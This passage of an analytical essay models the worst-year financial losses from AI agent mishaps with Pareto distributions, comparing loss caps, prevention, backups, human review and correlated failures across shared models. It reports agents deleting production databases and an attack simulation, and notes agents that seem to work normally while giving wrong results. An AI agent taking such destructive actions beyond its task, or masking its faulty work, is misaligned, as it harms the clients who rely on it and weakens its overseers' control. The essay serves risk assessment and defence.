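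If backups fail in 1 percent of deletions, regardless of the deletion's size, they reduce the chance of a large permanent loss by a factor of 100. With α = 1.5, the 1-in-1,000-year loss from deletions falls to about 1/22 of its former size. However, the tail exponent stays the same, so backups put no new limit on the largest possible loss.

The calculation is too optimistic if backups fail more often in the worst cases. PocketOS kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the database, so they protected against a mistaken change to a few records but not against the deletion of the whole volume. Such backups would lower a company's average loss by reducing the damage from most errors, but they would not reduce the loss in its worst year. Only the copies PocketOS had at another site reduced its largest loss.

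Companies also learn from failures. Replit separated its databases after its failure in July 2025, and Railway added its 48-hour delay after the one in April 2026. Each change blocked one way a large loss could happen on that company's platform, but did not protect customers elsewhere. A year after Replit's announcement, an agent again mistook a production database for a test one.

The case for a bounded tail is therefore strongest for the direct losses of a single company with enforced limits and separate backups. It is weaker for liability, because spending limits and backups do not cap what customers can claim after an agent reveals their data or gives dangerous advice. It is weakest for an insurer or a model provider, because one faulty update can cause losses at thousands of customers even if each has its own limits.

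## What counts of minor agent errors say about the worst year: a worked estimate

Even without enough loss records to fit a severity distribution, one can assume a distribution and work out how much a count of errors adds to it. Suppose a company runs AI agents for 400 client businesses and pays for all the damage they cause. Every input is an assumption:

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Costly mishaps per year, λ | 10,000 on average, with a Poisson count |
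| Severity distribution | Pareto, the same for every mishap |
| Scale, θ | $100 |
| Tail exponent, α | 1.5 in one version of the fleet, 1.1 in the other |

Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a model of this type suits agents better than the models banks use for bad loans, because harmful agent actions are rare, severe and have no stable base rate. The two exponents have weaker support because neither comes from data on agents. Both lie within the range Moscadelli found for bank losses, and Böcker and Klüppelberg tested their formula at the same two values.

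### Two fleets with the same count

For α = 1.5, the Pareto formula gives a single-loss estimate of about $100 × (10,000/0.001)^(1/1.5), or $4.6 million, at the 99.9 percent level. The table compares the two fleets:

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a mishap | $59 | $88 |
| Average cost of a mishap | $200 | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly total | $2.0 million | $10 million |
| 99% quantile, single-loss formula | $1.0 million | $28 million |
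| 99.9% quantile, single-loss formula | $4.6 million | $231 million |
| 99.9% quantile with the mean correction | $6.6 million | $241 million |

The two fleets have the same number of mishaps, and a typical mishap costs less than $100 in both, but their 1-in-1,000-year losses differ by a factor of 36.

For α = 1.5, the single-loss formula fails at the 99 percent level. It puts the 1-in-100-year total at $1.0 million, half the company's average annual loss. The mean correction raises the estimate to $3.0 million, which is about right. For α = 1.1, the correction is slightly too large. Counting only losses up to $231 million in the correction gives an estimate of about $239 million.

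With this many mishaps, the total is below its expected value in about 1/α of all years, which is two years in three for α = 1.5 and ten in eleven for α = 1.1. Half of all years cost less than $1.9 million in the first fleet and less than about $6 million in the second.

### What the count determines

According to the single-loss theorem, the chance of a very large yearly total depends on λ(1 − F(x)), the expected number of events per year that cost more than x. For the two fleets, these numbers are:

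| Cost of a single event | Events per year, α = 1.5 | Events per year, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above $1,000 | 274 | 715 |
| Above $10,000 | 10 | 62 |
| Above $100,000 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Above $1 million | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Above $10 million | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

A raw error count gives only the first row, but the worst year depends on the bottom rows. A higher count may raise the lower rows too, depending on which errors have increased.

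Suppose first that only the number of mishaps below $1,000 doubles, perhaps because an agent has started to issue many small duplicate refunds. The total count rises to between 19,000 and 20,000, depending on α. The number of events above $1 million stays the same, so the chance of a very large total hardly changes. The extra mishaps raise the expected total by $1.1 million for α = 1.5 and by $1.4 million for α = 1.1. The 1-in-1,000-year total rises by roughly the same amounts, which is an increase of 17 percent in the first fleet and less than 1 percent in the second.

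If the company instead signs up twice as many similar clients, the count rises to 20,000, nearly the same as in the previous case, but now the number of mishaps doubles in every row of the table. The chance that the year's total exceeds any given very high level also doubles. The single-loss estimate grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is about 1.6 for α = 1.5 and 1.9 for α = 1.1. It rises from $4.6 million to $7.4 million in the first fleet and from $231 million to $434 million in the second.

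Error counts are therefore relevant to the worst year. If the severity distribution is known and stays the same, the chance of a disaster is proportional to the count. But the count contains no information about the severity distribution, which in this example makes far more difference than doubling the count.

Recorded costs contain more information than a count of errors. If the costs follow a Pareto curve with a known θ, 10,000 costs from one year are enough to estimate α to within about 0.03, so the company could easily tell the two fleets apart. But the estimate assumes that the curve that fits losses of $100 and $10,000 continues to $100 million, which the records can't confirm.

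Suppose the fleet with α = 1.5 also has a rare kind of mishap that occurs once in 500 years on average and costs $200 million. The expected annual count of errors rises from 10,000 to 10,000.002, and ten years of records have a 98 percent chance of containing no such mishap. Yet the 1-in-1,000-year total rises from $6.6 million to about $202 million.

Attacks on agents could create a mixture of this kind. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attackers trigger only 3 percent of sessions, but those sessions make up 98 percent of the costliest 1 percent. A simulated attack makes harmful actions more likely, increases the amount at risk and makes recovery harder. Because an attack changes these factors together, multiplying their averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure is $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's settings for illustration, so the results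 show how ordinary sessions could be a poor guide to the worst ones, but not how often this happens.

### How little a quiet year proves

For α = 1.1, the fleet averages 0.4 events a year above $1 million. The chance of a year without one is e^(−0.4), so two years in three have none, and the chance of three such years in a row is 30 percent. The expected total is still $10 million, and the 1-in-1,000-year total is still about $240 million.

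Suppose a manager thinks both values of α are equally likely and looks only at whether a loss above $1 million has occurred. The probability of a year without one is 99 percent if α is 1.5 and 67 percent if α is 1.1. After one quiet year, the manager should raise the probability of the lighter tail from 50 to 60 percent. After three quiet years, that probability should be 76 percent, and it passes 95 percent after eight. A year with a loss above $1 million would shift the odds towards the heavier tail by about as much as eight quiet years shift them towards the lighter one.

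Eight years is too long to wait with a technology that changes within months, but a lower threshold gives an answer sooner. With α = 1.1, the fleet has about five losses a year above $100,000, and the chance of a year with none is less than 1 percent. With α = 1.5, that chance is nearly three in four. One year without a loss above $100,000 is strong evidence against α = 1.1, although it can't rule out a separate, rarer kind of disaster.

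### Fewer mishaps or smaller ones

The company could spend its safety budget on preventing mishaps or on limiting how much each one can cost. For α = 1.1, the results are:

| | Median year | Expected yearly total | 1-in-1,000-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $6.0 million | $10 million | about $240 million |
| Half as many mishaps of every size | $2.9 million | $5 million | about $127 million |
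| No single loss above $1 million | $5.9 million | $6 million | about $10 million |

Preventing half of the mishaps saves the company about $3 million in a typical year and cuts the 1-in-1,000-year total by a little under half. The cap saves almost nothing in a typical year, because most years have no loss that reaches it, but it cuts the 1-in-1,000-year total by about 96 percent. To get the same reduction through prevention alone, the company would have to prevent 97 percent of its mishaps, leaving about 310 a year.

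The cap is so effective because it removes the heavy tail that the single-loss theorem requires. One loss can no longer produce an arbitrarily large total. A total far above $10 million now requires many losses near $1 million in the same year, and the fleet averages only 0.4 losses a year that reach the cap. The chance of a total above $20 million falls from about 2 percent to less than 1 in a trillion.

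The cap also lowers the average loss beyond the quantile. The uncapped fleet loses more than $240 million in one year in 1,000, and its average loss in those years is about $2.5 billion, because the average Pareto loss above a high level is α/(α − 1) times that level, or 11 times for α = 1.1. The capped fleet loses only slightly more than $10 million on average in its worst one in 1,000 years.

For α = 1.5, the choice matters less. Halving the number of mishaps reduces the 1-in-1,000-year total from $6.6 million to $3.9 million, and the cap reduces it to a little over $3 million. Prevention also saves about $1 million in an ordinary year, so a company confident of the lighter tail might reasonably prefer prevention. If the company doesn't know α, the cap is the safer choice because it works well in both cases.

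### Which limits are real caps

These results require that no mishap can cost more than $1 million under any circumstances. Few of the usual safeguards guarantee that.

A spending limit that a bank enforces comes closest, but only for direct payments and only if it covers the whole event. A limit of $1,000 per payment does not cover the whole event, because an agent stuck in a loop can make 5,000 such payments.

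Permissions cap losses if they make the harmful action impossible. Nagaraj and Lee compare this kind of prevention with two weaker controls, human review and measures that make damage reversible. They prove that if an action can't be undone, no amount of review or reversibility keeps the average of the worst losses within a limit. The proof assumes that review can't intercept such actions, so the result follows almost directly.

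Their simulation is more informative because its reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful actions they look at. But reviewers have limited time, and dangerous actions often come in bursts. Even with the most review possible, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible catastrophe. At a million sessions a year, that would be 660 catastrophes. Review lowers λ for the worst events but does not limit how large the loss from each one can be.

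Few published figures show how many real agents have firm limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's API. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring about the average action, but 0.8 percent of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. The 80 percent figure also doesn't separate restricted permissions, which can be a firm limit, from human approval, which can't.

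The same study found that people check less in advance as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns rather than 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well when a long programming task starts to go wrong, but nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took an agent to delete PocketOS's data.

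Backups can turn a permanent loss of data into a few hours of downtime. Xu and colleagues accordingly advise companies to change an action's irreversibility score if they have backups or an approval process. But backups can't recall a payment or a leaked file, and they sometimes fail. A safeguard that usually holds a loss to $1 million and sometimes fails completely has the following effect on the fleet with α = 1.1:

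| How often the cap fails | 1-in-1,000-year total |
|---|---|
| Never | about $10 million |
| 1 time in 100 | about $11 million |
| 1 time in 10 | about $34 million |
| Always | about $240 million |

With a failure rate of 1 percent, the 1-in-10,000-year total is about $34 million, even though that rate looks harmless at this level. If the safeguard fails mainly in the largest losses, as PocketOS's ordinary backups did, the company's totals are much closer to those in the last row.

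An insurance policy can limit the insurer's loss without reducing the total damage. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently limit their exposure to AI with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars and with exclusions, for example for large outages at model providers. If the fleet had a policy with a $30 million limit and suffered a $231 million loss, the company would pay the other $201 million itself. Contracts can also shift losses. According to Xu and colleagues, providers often disclaim responsibility for indirect damage, which leaves their customers with the cost.

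Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no real equivalent of bank capital, because a reserve fund can't retrieve stolen data or reverse a destructive action. The fleet model treats such harm as a dollar loss like any other. That is adequate for estimating what the company will have to pay, but not for judging how much harm its agents do to others.

### One flaw in many deployments

In the model, mishaps are independent, but all 400 clients may use agents built on the same AI model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how agents with the same underlying model can fail simultaneously on the same input. Adding a second agent to check the first may then not help, because if both make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation.

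The capped fleet's 1-in-1,000-year total is $10 million. But if, once in 200 years, a faulty model update costs each of the 400 clients $250,000, their combined loss is $100 million, even though each client's loss is well below the $1 million cap.

These 400 mishaps should be counted as one event, like the claims from the CDK Global attack. Entered as a single $100 million loss with a yearly probability of 0.5 percent, they raise the 1-in-1,000-year total from $10 million to about $107 million. If the company enters them separately, the total rises by little more than $500,000.

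Capping each client's loss therefore does not cap the total loss from one event. The company could limit that loss by sending each update to 20 clients first and waiting long enough to notice faults. The same flaw would then cost $5 million, and the 1-in-1,000-year total would be about $12 million. The number of mishaps would be almost the same in all these cases.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated a less extreme case, in which a shared model makes failures correlated but not identical. They calculated how much money per agent would cover losses at the 99 percent level. For a single agent, the amount is $2,245. For 256 independent agents, it falls to $153 each because good and bad results largely cancel out. If the 256 agents share a model, it is $782 each, about five times as much as for independent agents. This ratio depends on the strength of the correlation, which they assumed and did not measure.

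Using several AI providers helps if one provider's service goes down, and Trout and colleagues note that most developers of agent applications keep a second provider ready for that case. It may help less if the models make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models. Sharing a provider did not predict the correlation. Until someone tests whether this holds outside financial markets, a company shouldn't treat agents from two providers as independent.

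### When agents gain access

The model also holds θ and α fixed, although agents' work is changing. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use. Tools for reading and analysing information made up the rest. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. Most action tools are for medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tools.

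Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. By comparing tasks with freelance job advertisements, it estimated that the value of a typical task also rose by about 25 percent. If mistakes on more valuable tasks cost proportionally more, θ rises by 25 percent and so does every quantile.

New access could instead change α. An agent that gains access to a payment system may still make mostly cheap mistakes, while its worst possible mistake becomes far more expensive. Starting from the fleet with α = 1.5, the two kinds of change compare as follows:

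| | Expected yearly total | Events above $100,000 | 1-in-1,000-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fleet | $2.0 million | one in 3.2 years | $6.6 million |
| Every mishap costs 25% more | $2.5 million | one in 2.3 years | $8.3 million |
| α falls from 1.5 to 1.4 | $2.5 million | one in 1.6 years | $12.5 million |

Both changes raise the average cost of a mishap from $200 to $250 and leave the count at 10,000. A company that tracks only the count and the average cost can't distinguish them, even though one raises the 1-in-1,000-year total by a quarter and the other nearly doubles it. Events above $100,000 happen once every 2.3 years under one change and once every 1.6 years under the other, but it would take many years to notice the difference.

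A company would learn about such a change sooner by tracking its cause. It knows when it gave its agents access to a payment system, and it can re-estimate the largest possible loss that day.

### What to record instead

A useful record helps to estimate how many events per year cost more than a large amount x. For that purpose, a company can ignore most of its 10,000 mishaps and describe the others in more detail:

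- **Cost.** Record the full cost of every mishap above a threshold such as $1,000, including what clients and other people lost, and update it as bills and claims arrive. The fleet would have 274 or 715 such records a year.
- **Cause.** Note the AI model, its version and the error behind the mishap, and combine all losses with the same cause into one event.
- **Reach.** Write down the most the agent could have destroyed, spent or revealed with the access it had at the time.
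- **What stopped it.** An enforced limit will probably stop the next mishap too. An alert employee may not, and luck won't. For backups, note when someone last restored data from them successfully.
- **Amount of work.** Track the number of tasks and any change in permissions, so that growth does not look like declining reliability.

The database that Trout and colleagues propose for insurers would cover much of this, including the model, the product version, root causes, estimated losses and logs of the agent's actions. Their preliminary list does not include how much the agent could have reached. They also warn that agents often appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. A low error count may therefore mean only that nobody is checking the results.

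An agent's reach matters most for mishaps that cost nothing. Suppose an agent deletes an empty test database using a key that opens 20 databases, one of which holds live client data worth $5 million. The deletion would appear in an error log as harmless, but if the agent picked its target more or less at random, the mistake had a 1 in 20 chance of costing $5 million. Nuclear regulators make the same kind of estimate for accident precursors.

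If the company has four such deletions in a year, it should expect a $5 million loss from this cause alone about once every five years. Even the fleet with α = 1.1 has a loss above $5 million only about once every 15 years. The four deletions would add nothing to the year's costs and almost nothing to a count of 10,000 errors, but they would show that the company's risk of a $5 million loss is several times as high as the heavier of the two curves implies.
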